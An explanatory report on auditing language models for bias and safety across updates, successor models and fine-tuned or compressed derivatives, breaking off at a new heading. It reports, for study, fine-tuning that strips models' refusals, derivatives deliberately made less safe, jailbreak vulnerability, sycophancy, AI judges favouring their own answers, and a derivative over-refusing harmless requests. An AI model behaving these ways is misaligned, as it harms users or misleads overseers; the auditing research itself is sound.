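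Ceross and Zhu calculate the interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws cases at random from the audit's data and recalculates D each time. The "percentile" method takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The "basic" method flips that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −1.9 and the percentile interval runs from −3.0 to −0.2, the basic interval runs from −3.6 to −0.8. Both have the same width, but only the basic one would lead the auditor to report a reduction. They also tried a basic interval based on smaller redrawn samples.

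Ceross and Zhu compared the methods in 2,000 simulated audits covering 20 histories of model updates. Each audit had ten reporting periods of 1,250 cases each. Because the data were simulated, they could check each verdict against the true change.

| Method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
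| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller samples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from the percentile to the basic method produced nearly five times as many correct verdicts and more than 14 times as many wrong ones. Among audits that reached a verdict, the share of wrong ones rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. In 13 of the basic method's 43 wrong verdicts, the auditor would have announced a reduction that hadn't happened. This could reassure a company that an update had helped when the gap had grown.

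These figures show that a company or regulator shouldn't choose a method because it gives more definite answers. They also suggest that an honest re-audit of this size will often be inconclusive, as 96% were with the percentile method. But the figures come from one selected setting, and the basic method did better in some others, so they don't show that auditors should always use percentile intervals.

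An update can narrow the gap in error rates between two groups while raising the error rate for one of them. Ceross and Zhu applied updated models to US census records, where a false positive meant wrongly predicting that someone had a job. Updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points, but the rate among Black people rose by 0.56 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the records by how many people each represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead. Auditors should therefore report each group's rates before and after an update as well as the gap, and state which population the figures describe.

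### Checking the disparity continuously

An auditor who doesn't know when updates will happen could send the hiring tool 100 new pairs of applications every week. As with the hourly checks for changes, an ordinary test at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms. Even for a tool that treats both groups alike all year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Adding each week's pairs to the earlier ones and testing the whole collection again doesn't solve this. An ordinary test limits false alarms to 5% only if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. An auditor who retests every week and stops at the first significant result has a higher risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance for random variation to look significant.

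Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that allows the auditor to look as often as they like. It imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the tool is unfair. Before each pair, the gambler decides which group to bet on and what fraction of the money to stake. Suppose the bet is half the money on the White-named candidate. If the tool selects only that candidate, the gambler's money grows by half. If it selects only the Black-named candidate, the money halves. If it treats both the same, nothing changes. In general, with λ as the fraction staked:

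new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (W − B))

W is 1 if the tool selects the White-named candidate and 0 if it doesn't, and B is defined the same way for the Black-named candidate. A negative λ is a bet on the Black-named candidate.

If the tool is fair, wins and losses balance and the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because if more than 5% of gamblers reached $20 and stopped there, their money alone would push the average above $1. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare the tool unfair once the gambler has $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test. To limit that chance to 1%, the auditor would set the target at $100.

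For the tool in the opening example, 11% of pairs favoured only the White-named candidate and 2% only the Black-named one. A gambler who always bet half their money on the White-named candidate would reach $20 after roughly 100 pairs. The actual method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on past results, so it would probably take somewhat longer. Half the disparity would require at least four times as many pairs. The pairs also have to be new, because if the auditor reused the same 100 every week, a chance imbalance among them would keep adding to the gambler's winnings.

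Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. A standard correction halves the permitted false-alarm rate with each test, from 2.5% on the first to below 0.005% on the tenth, so real unfairness takes longer to detect. The betting test almost always detected unfairness faster at the same rate of false alarms.

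The test also works if the model changes partway through. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the switch sooner than the corrected ordinary test and stayed within its limit on false alarms. But it is designed for disparities that persist, and may miss one that lasts only a few days.

An alarm means the tool was unfair at some point while the auditor was watching, but the latest version may not be unfair. After a known update, the auditor can restart the test with $1, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

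Very small disparities may not matter to the employer, so Chugg and colleagues also provide a version that tests whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. The test takes longer when the gap is only slightly above that tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points would take at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 10.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the tool is fair, because the betting test may not have run for long enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can also conclude that the gap is within the tolerance. After each answer, the test compares how well the evidence so far fits a gap within the tolerance with how well it fits a gap above it. The auditor stops when one explanation fits sufficiently better than the other, or when the budget runs out.

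This method is less suitable for a tool that keeps changing, because it assumes that the model stays fixed during the audit. Its stopping rules also lack the betting test's exact limit on errors. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the audits often used up their budget without reaching a verdict, and seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions helped little. For a tool with a gap of 4.8 points and a tolerance of 5, the next update could easily arrive before the auditor had enough evidence about the current version.

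## Successor models: which findings persist

After Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` in June, the January audit of the hiring tool described a model that nobody could use. Until someone audits `gemini-3.5-flash`, the employer has only the old result. That result is evidence about the new model to the extent that the new model shares whatever caused the disparity in the old one.

Some findings are likely to hold across models. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a pattern in that text can turn up in all of them. Facchini expected language models to favour founders from elite universities because investors have usually rewarded an elite education, and the training data reflect those decisions. Companies also use similar methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Providers build some successors from earlier models, either by training the same base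 model further or by training a new model partly on an old one's answers.

But a successor can also differ. The provider may have fixed a problem that critics publicised, as Microsoft largely did after *Gender Shades*. A more capable model may avoid mistakes that its predecessor made through lack of ability. The provider may also have changed its training aims, for example from pleasing people in conversation to finishing long programming tasks, and unintentionally altered how the model reads a résumé.

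If these are the main reasons, mistakes should disappear faster than preferences. Companies compete to remove mistakes, but a preference for Harvard graduates doesn't lower a model's score on any popular benchmark, and few people complain about it.

### Fifty findings on twenty models

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study, is the broadest test so far. It retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. (Zou also co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4 and the prime numbers.) Eight developers released the 20 models between July 2024 and September 2026. They included large and small models, both open-weight and closed.

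One of the 50 findings dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou repeated the test with its original prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely invented a citation, though some other new models still did.

To compare findings as different as fake citations and social bias, Queen and Zou converted each result into a relative effect size:

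e = effect in newer models / effect in the original paper

If e is 1, the effect is as strong as it was in the original paper, and if e is 0, it has gone. For each finding, they fitted a trend line through the results of the 20 models, ordered by release date, and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if that value was one-fifth or less. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the threshold for Walters and Wilder's finding is:

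0.2 × 55% = 11%

So the finding could count as expired even if one citation in nine was still fake.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters in a word; inventing citations; overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases; judges' preference for longer answers; vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards |
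| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges' preference for their own answers; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven choice of "random" numbers |

More than three-quarters of the findings had expired or weakened, and Queen and Zou report that most did so within 15 months of publication.

Most of the expired findings were failures at some task, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. A few were faults of conduct, like abandoning a correct answer when the user objected or leaking private details from a meeting into its summary. The weakened group included some persistent limitations, such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A.

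This fits the expectation that mistakes disappear faster than preferences, and Iacono's prediction that claims about what AI can or cannot do would quickly become outdated. But a finding's topic was a poor guide to whether it lasted. Five of nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of eleven about deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). If topic made no difference, those counts would have been about four and five. Three of the ten findings about models that judge, review or rate persisted or strengthened, compared with about two expected from the overall rate.

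AI judges' preference for their own answers is one of the clearer cases of a bias that persists in better models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it worse. In hiring, a similar preference might help applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer's tool runs on. A paired test that changes only the applicants' names wouldn't detect this.

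The uneven random choices have a useful side, since the fingerprints that Miao and colleagues used to tell models apart depend on them.

### What the 44% does not cover

The most relevant result for anyone holding a bias audit is that the remaining social biases mostly weakened. This result comes from widely cited findings, which are unusual, so it doesn't show that most bias findings will soon be out of date. Striking results attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck, so a repeat would tend to find a smaller effect even if nothing had changed. Developers are also likely to work on famous failures first. An employer's unpublished finding about one hiring tool gives a developer like Google no reason to fix anything, so it may well last longer.

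A newer model may also pass an old test because it has memorised the answer, even if it still has the weakness the test was meant to detect. For example, people have discussed the number of r's in "strawberry" so often online that a newer model may have learned the answer without getting better at counting letters.

The measure also can't be applied to a finding of no effect, because it divides the new effect by the old one, which in that case is zero. This limitation matters a great deal for the employer in the opening example. A study of how 50 reported effects faded provides almost no evidence about how often a new model introduces a bias that its predecessor didn't have.

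Newer models can still be biased after a finding has expired. One expired finding was that models preferred research abstracts written by AI to those written by people. In Queen and Zou's fitted trend, this preference had reversed, so newer models may now favor abstracts written by people.

The trend lines hide differences between models as well. Suppose an effect has vanished from 17 of 20 models and is as strong as ever in the other three. The average is:

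3 / 20 = 0.15

If release dates made no difference, the trend line would be flat at 0.15 and the finding would count as expired. Yet a company using one of those three models would have the original problem in full. Queen and Zou say that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models. Their trend lines also combine models from eight developers and don't follow any one product from version to version, whereas a vendor usually moves from a particular old model to a particular new one.

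### Four successors in Facchini's audit

Facchini's Study 2 uses the same pitch and founders to compare the four original models with the successors their providers offered a year later.

Founders from elite universities received more money on average in all 16 runs, which covered ten models from five providers. This elite-education premium appeared for at least 34 of the 36 names in 14 of the runs. In the other two, both of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it appeared for 25 names in September 2026 and 24 in October. Women also received more than men in every run.

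The size of the premium was much less stable. The table gives it in euros and as Cohen's d, which is the premium divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Original and successor | Premium, original | Premium, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
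| DeepSeek: V3.1, V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral: Large 2411, Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

In euros, the premium rose in two pairs and fell in two. The two measures also disagree about what happened. Mistral's successor gave elite founders a smaller bonus than the original had, but its d more than doubled, because its amounts varied far less:

24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23

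19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.50

Mistral's bias grew when measured by d but shrank when measured in euros, so two auditors who each reported only one measure would reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The euro figure is more useful for working out how much money a founder loses, while d is more informative about how often an elite founder comes out ahead.

Each successor differed significantly from its original when all nine of the audit's comparisons were taken together. The evidence that the elite premium itself changed is weaker. After correction for 36 tests (nine comparisons in each of four pairs), only DeepSeek's change was significant. The OpenAI premium nearly doubled in euros, but that could easily be chance (corrected p = 0.600). GPT-5.6 Sol's d also varied, rising from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second. Five weeks later, it was 0.17 for a whole run.

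### DeepSeek's premium moves to a different decision

DeepSeek's models, unlike most of the others, turned down many founders, so a premium could appear in who received money or in how much they received. In the older DeepSeek model, it appeared mainly in the amount. The funding rates below are calculated from the overall rates and the gaps that Facchini reports, given that half the founders had attended an elite university.

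| | V3.1 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Elite founders funded | 62.3% | 90.7% |
| Other founders funded | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Gap in funding rate | 6.8 points | 33.5 points |
| Extra amount for elite founders, among those funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |

Under the new model, founders from less prestigious universities were much less likely than elite founders to get any funding. The ratio of the two funding rates fell from 0.89 under the old model to 0.63. An auditor who checked only the amounts that funded founders received would have missed this change and concluded that the premium had fallen by more than two-thirds. Education isn't a protected characteristic, but if the groups had been men and women applying for jobs, the new model would have failed the four-fifths rule, which the old model would have passed.

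The last row compares two differently selected groups, because the new model funded nearly all the elite founders and only some of the others. Facchini therefore treats the figure as a description. An investment fund would still see this figure if it looked only at the deals it had made.

### The extra year

For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini tested the original model in September 2025 and its successor in September 2026. Those comparisons mix the effect of the new model with the effects of anything else that changed in between, such as how the company served its models. Only the OpenAI comparison avoids this problem, because Facchini tested both models on the same day.

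GPT-4.1's premium fell by about €4,000 over the extra year, which gives a rough idea of how much that year could matter. If Facchini had compared the successor with the 2025 figure, the increase would have been about €8,000 instead of €12,000. GPT-4.1's drift is nearly as large as Mistral's change of €4,393, but DeepSeek's change was about 11 times larger. Serving changes alone are therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's change, though GPT-4.1 is only one model and others may drift more.

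Facchini ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning, but couldn't switch it off in Gemini 3.7 Flash. A customer who left reasoning on in the first two might get different results.

These problems matter for working out what caused the change, but they matter less to an employer with a year-old audit and a new model, because both the model and the date have changed for that employer too. Whatever the cause, the old figure was a poor estimate of the new one.

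### Six pitches

In Study 3, Facchini tested whether the premium was general or appeared only when the start-up sold language lessons. Six models were run on the original pitch and on five others, for companies in logistics software, financial technology, climate technology, health technology and online marketplaces, for a total of 36 combinations of model and pitch.

The elite premium was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 36 after correction for multiple testing. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one, climate technology, the premium was about zero (d = −0.01). Two of that model's results fell very close to the significance threshold, on opposite sides, so the count could easily have been 32 or 34.

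This is better evidence for a shared preference than Study 2, because Facchini wrote down the expected direction before collecting the data. Strictly speaking, the prediction failed, because Facchini expected every combination to show the premium. Facchini also changed the main outcome and the statistical test afterwards to match the earlier studies. But the originally planned outcome gives the same count under the stricter test, 33 of 36, with slightly different exceptions.

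The size of the premium also varied across the six pitches. For each model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. Every model worked through the pitches in the same order, so some of that variation may have come from the time of day rather than the type of company.

The OpenAI results show that a shared preference may not be permanent. GPT-4.1 had a d above 0.20 on all six pitches. Its successor averaged 0.17, and an auditor who tested the successor with only the climate pitch would have found no premium.

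Facchini's premium lasted better than most of Queen and Zou's findings, probably because it was large and widespread from the start and developers have had little reason to remove it. Racial bias may not last as well, because developers have strong reasons to reduce it.

### Auditing a class of models

If a whole class of models shares a preference, an auditor could test the class. Facchini proposes auditing all of a provider's successive models, arguing that the evidence would still apply after a change of model. Reiter (2026) similarly argues to researchers, in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, that tables ranking models soon describe obsolete ones, but that a problem found in every tested model is much more interesting because it may be generic.

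Some made-up probabilities show why several models are better than one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something in the common training data gives every model a certain bias. If not, each model has its own 20% chance of having it. Before any audit, the chance that the next model is biased is:

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20) = 28%

If an auditor finds the bias in one model, the chance that the next model has it rises to about 49%. If the auditor finds it in three models, the chance rises to about 95%, because the bias is unlikely to have arisen by accident three separate times.

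That calculation depends on the three models being independent apart from the suspected common cause. Three versions from one provider may share a flaw that only that provider's training produces, which would make them a good guide to its fourth version but a poor one to other providers' models. Facchini's theory is about models that learned from similar data, while the proposal is about one provider's successive models, so an auditor would have to decide which group the audit was for.

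Researchers often make claims about a whole class of AI models without testing a range of them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a limitation they acknowledged. A study led by a Brown University researcher tested models from three companies, including GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards (Axios, *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026). Testing models from several companies gives better evidence that a problem is common, but in this study only among models that were already old.

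Even a perfect record leaves room for exceptions. All ten of Facchini's models favoured elite founders on the original pitch. If 26% of models in the class had no such preference, ten models picked at random would still all show it about one time in 20:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

Facchini didn't pick the ten models at random, and no auditor can include ones that don't exist yet. A class audit can therefore give an employer good reason to expect a bias in the next model, but it can't show that the bias will be there.

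An average across models is much less useful for showing that a particular product is safe. Suppose nine models have a racial disparity of 1 point and a tenth has a disparity of 9 points. The average is 1.8 points, which would look reassuring to an employer whose tool runs on the tenth. The employer's system prompt could also create a disparity that appears in none of the ten. An applicant who thinks the tool rejected them because of race needs evidence about that specific tool.

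A class audit also has to measure more than one outcome. If a regulator had chosen in 2025 to measure only the amount invested in funded founders, DeepSeek's new model would have looked like an improvement. Facchini recommends that companies audit the funding decision as well as the amount.

A class finding can be correct but too vague for the decision at hand. In Facchini's data, the elite premium rose from 0.41 to 0.61 and the premium for women from 0.25 to 0.47 between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, within five weeks. "Gemini models favour elite founders and women" was true of both versions, but a fund that limited each premium to 0.5 would have been within both limits in September and over the elite limit in October.

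A class audit is best used to help decide what to test in each product. An employer that knows a certain bias is common among current models can check for it first whenever the model behind its tool changes, and can require the vendor to show that the tool is an exception. The employer would still need to test its own tool to measure the bias.

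## Fine-tuned and compressed derivatives

When anyone can download a model, developers alter its weights and publish the results under new names. An auditor may then have thousands of derivatives to test, compared with one successor when a provider replaces a hosted model.

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor had built it on a downloadable model. The vendor could fine-tune all the weights on past hiring decisions. A cheaper option is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones alone. LoRA, the usual kind, stores the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two narrow grids. If the large grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the narrow ones are 16 wide, the vendor has to train:

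2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

The large grid has about 16.8 million entries, so this is less than 1% as many. The vendor could train an adapter for each of 50 clients and end up with 50 derivatives of one audited model.

Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Distillation can change more than quantization does, because it trains a smaller model to imitate the audited one, and the smaller model may contain none of the audited model's weights.

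Developers also combine these methods. DeepSeek trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from DeepSeek's own much larger R1 model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted 608 fine-tuned versions of the resulting model by January 2026. An audit of Qwen or of R1 would cover only part of what shaped those versions.

### How many there are and what their makers report

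Hugging Face's *Models* page, the largest public catalogue, lists about 3.2 million models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is over 300,000. An auditor who tested one derivative an hour without stopping would finish 24 a day, far fewer than the 180 to 210 added.

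Most of these models get little use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of downloads, but that is still about 44,000 models. The popular ones aren't always the originals. In early December, DeepSeek's own copy of its V4.1 Flash model showed 117,000 downloads, while a compressed copy from another group showed 1.38 million. Qwen's developers published only 54 of 28,531 conversions of their models to GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers.

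Few makers of derivatives report anything about safety. Han and Takahashi looked at the model cards, or description pages, of 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters based on four small models. Only 147, or 5.5%, documented any safety-related aim or measure. That figure overstates how many makers ran a test, because it includes models whose cards said the maker had removed refusals.

Documentation looks better among the most popular models, many of which are originals from large companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety fields in 75.2% of the cards for the 500 most-downloaded models. But many contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested the model. Information about bias is less common. *When Models Meet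 Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 18% provided any.

It is tempting to cite the original model's audit for a derivative, because the derivative's name usually includes the original's, its own model card may contain nothing to cite, and a proper audit can cost more than the fine-tuning did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that cards get shorter and rely more on templates further down a line of derivatives.

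### Harmless training data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used 14,624 examples from each of two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times with a different random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each one.

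They tested 150 saved copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, covering hate speech, crime, fake news and unqualified medical or legal advice. The score is the share of requests that the model substantially fulfils, as judged by another language model. Fine-tuning raised the score considerably for both models on both collections. After four passes through Dolly, some copies of the Llama model fulfilled about three-quarters or more of the requests.

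To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same ordinary questions. This made it only slightly less safe, so most of the earlier loss of safety seems to have come from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service, where one run on Dolly cost $37.95. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers. A vendor can't assume the same will happen with a model it downloads and alters itself.

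### Near-identical runs with different scores

An auditor of a fine-tuned model has two problems. The model's behaviour may have shifted, and the score may be too unstable to show by how much. In the most extreme case in the experiment, two Llama models with the same training data, settings and number of passes scored 73% and 82%. The difference on 440 requests is:

(0.82 − 0.73) × 440 ≈ 40 requests

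Part of this came from the random choice of words in each answer. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user on one attempt for asking and wrote racist abuse on another. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that variation, but the models from the five training runs still scored differently.

A vendor that retrains its model every month with the same script makes a new derivative every month. An auditor who tested the 73% version in January and the 82% version in February might attribute the difference to a change in the data or settings that never happened. Testing one model several times would show how much its answers vary. To learn how much models trained with the same script differ, the auditor would need several of them, which few vendors are likely to supply unless a client insists.

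### When a broken answer counts as a dangerous one

Three of the same researchers worked on a follow-up in June 2026. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety score can mislead unless the auditor also checks what the model can still do. The researchers fine-tuned four models on five datasets, sent each version 1,840 unsafe requests, and used Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies unsafe content, to judge the answers.

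Four of the datasets had answers that a computer could check. For each combination of model and dataset, the table uses the fine-tuned version that was most accurate at its task.

| Model and training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, school maths | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
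| Qwen-3-8B, multiple-choice science | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42.1% | 87.3% | 9.4% | 17.1% |

The harmful share rose in 11 of the 16 combinations and fell in the other five. The big increases in the two multiple-choice rows are suspicious because models trained to answer science questions with a single letter had begun to answer safety questions the same way. A reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help, but Llama Guard classified many such replies as unsafe. The fivefold increase for Qwen-3-8B therefore probably overstates how much more dangerous the model became.

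Task accuracy alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, since these models were very good at multiple choice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. It is high for many incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format the fine-tuned model will use.

The choice of test affected the results even when the answers made sense. After training on school maths, the larger Llama model appeared safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. The choice of judge could also reverse a trend. As the smallest Llama model trained longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful, while SORRY-Bench's judge counted more as compliant. These measures can differ because an answer can comply without doing harm. For example, one model in the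 2025 study responded to a request for insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge still counted the request as fulfilled.

A hiring audit can be misleading in a similar way. If fine-tuning breaks the tool so that it rejects every application, the audit will find no racial disparity. The selection rates would reveal that failure, but the auditor should also check that the tool can still distinguish strong applications from weak ones.

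### Derivatives that people actually publish

Unlike the Canadian researchers, who made their own derivatives, Han and Takahashi tested ones that other people had published, including 11 made from the finished versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyberattacks, excessive refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. The table shows how five of the 11 differed from the original, in percentage points. A negative number always means a worse result.

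| Derivative | Refusing harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversation, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama, calling outside software | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen, competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

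Eight of the 11 models had become worse at refusing harmful requests, including two whose makers had deliberately trained or altered them to be less safe. A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how its safety changed. The model trained on a content-safety dataset lost more safety than either of the two that were deliberately made less safe. The Qwen model for using tools gained the most safety, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

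Han and Takahashi chose derivatives with relatively informative model cards, so the results don't measure what share of all public derivatives are unsafe, but they do show that a vendor can't reliably estimate the loss from a description of the training.

### Whether bias carries over

Refusals depend heavily on the later stages of training, whereas a model can pick up social biases from its pretraining text. This gives some reason to expect bias to survive fine-tuning better than refusals do. Researchers call this idea the bias transfer hypothesis.

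In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues reduced the bias in a base model, the product of the first stage of training, before fine-tuning it to classify texts. This did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifier, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better than bias in the base model did. But *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which studied image classifiers, found that biases from the first stage can persist even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain them.

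More recent work on language models has found that biases largely persist after general-purpose training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions were somewhat less biased, but for Mistral and Falcon models the correlation between gender bias before and after fine-tuning was above 0.98.

The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is that high. Suppose a base model favours men by 10, 20 and 30 points for three occupations, and the fine-tuned version favours them by 5, 10 and 15. The correlation is exactly 1, although every gap has halved. An audit of the base model would correctly predict which occupation has the largest gap, but would overstate all three gaps.

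These results are compatible if the content of the fine-tuning data matters. A general collection of instructions contains little about who should get a job, so training on it is unlikely to change a model's preferences among applicants much. But if a vendor fine-tunes on its past hiring decisions, and the recruiters favoured White applicants, a model that had no racial disparity in January could learn one. An audit of the original model is therefore probably a better guide to a derivative trained on general conversation than to one trained on the kind of decisions it will make.

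### What compression does

Quantization changes almost every weight in a model by rounding it to one of a limited number of values. It may therefore not be safer than fine-tuning, even though it doesn't teach the model anything new.

| Bits per weight | Permitted values | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 |

Practical methods round more cleverly than this, but they have the same number of values to choose from. The effect on safety seems to grow as the number of bits falls. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 2-bit versions were more vulnerable to misuse than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Fraser and colleagues' own results suggest that 4-bit storage does limited damage by itself, since the Llama model trained on its own answers also used 4-bit weights and lost little safety.

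The most relevant evidence on disparities covered so far is Zhang and Chu's test of an 8-bit format. The format changed few of their smaller model's decisions but noticeably raised the larger model's selection rate on one task, so even 8-bit storage isn't always harmless. Many public copies use 4 bits or fewer, and an 8-bit result is weak evidence about those.

Several people can compress the same original to 4 bits with different methods and get different weights, so the label "4-bit" doesn't identify a single model. An auditor should record the exact file, as well as the name of the original and the number of bits.

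### What a derivative can inherit

A vendor with an audit of the original model can still use parts of that audit for a derivative. How much it can use depends on what the auditor found and how the vendor made the derivative.

| Finding about the original | After fine-tuning | After quantization | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training data included certain texts | Still true, but the vendor has added data | Still true | True of the teacher, not necessarily of the student |
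| It has a particular weakness | Test for it first | Probably still there | Test for it, since the student may have copied it |
| It refuses dangerous requests | Measure again | Measure again, especially at low precision | Measure again |
| It shows little racial disparity | Measure again | Compare decisions on the same applications | Measure again |

Findings about training data are the easiest to carry over to derivatives. If an auditor finds that the original model was trained on the answers to a public benchmark, high scores on that benchmark are suspect for every model fine-tuned from the original. The finding doesn't carry over in the same way to distilled models, because a student is trained on the teacher's answers rather than the teacher's training data. Chae and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way, so a user often can't tell whether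 a model's manner of refusing came from its own developer or from another company's model.

A weakness found in the original model is a warning about its derivatives. If a hiring model rates applicants lower for having a career break, the vendor should check every derivative for the same problem. Finding no weakness in the original is much less useful, since fine-tuning can introduce one.

These derivatives are easier to retest than the successors of a hosted model. Anyone who has saved the original weights can run them years later, so the vendor can still compare the original and the derivative on the same applications. It can also keep the exact file it tested, which updates to the public copy won't affect. A vendor that makes 50 adapters for 50 clients still has to run the comparison 50 times, but it has to prepare the applications and the original's answers only once.

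## One model in different deployments

Two employers can run the same model weights on the same day and still need separate audits, because their system prompts and applicants differ. Reynolds warns that the phrase "the model" hides such differences. When a developer tests "the model" and a customer then uses it, the shared name makes the test result seem to apply to the customer's deployment. Before linking one study to another, Reynolds would check that they match in object tested, population, conditions, outcome and period.

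Developers often respond to a critical audit by pointing to a mismatch of this kind. They are often partly right, but people don't always use the model in the setting the developers would have preferred for the audit.

### Rekognition and the choice of threshold

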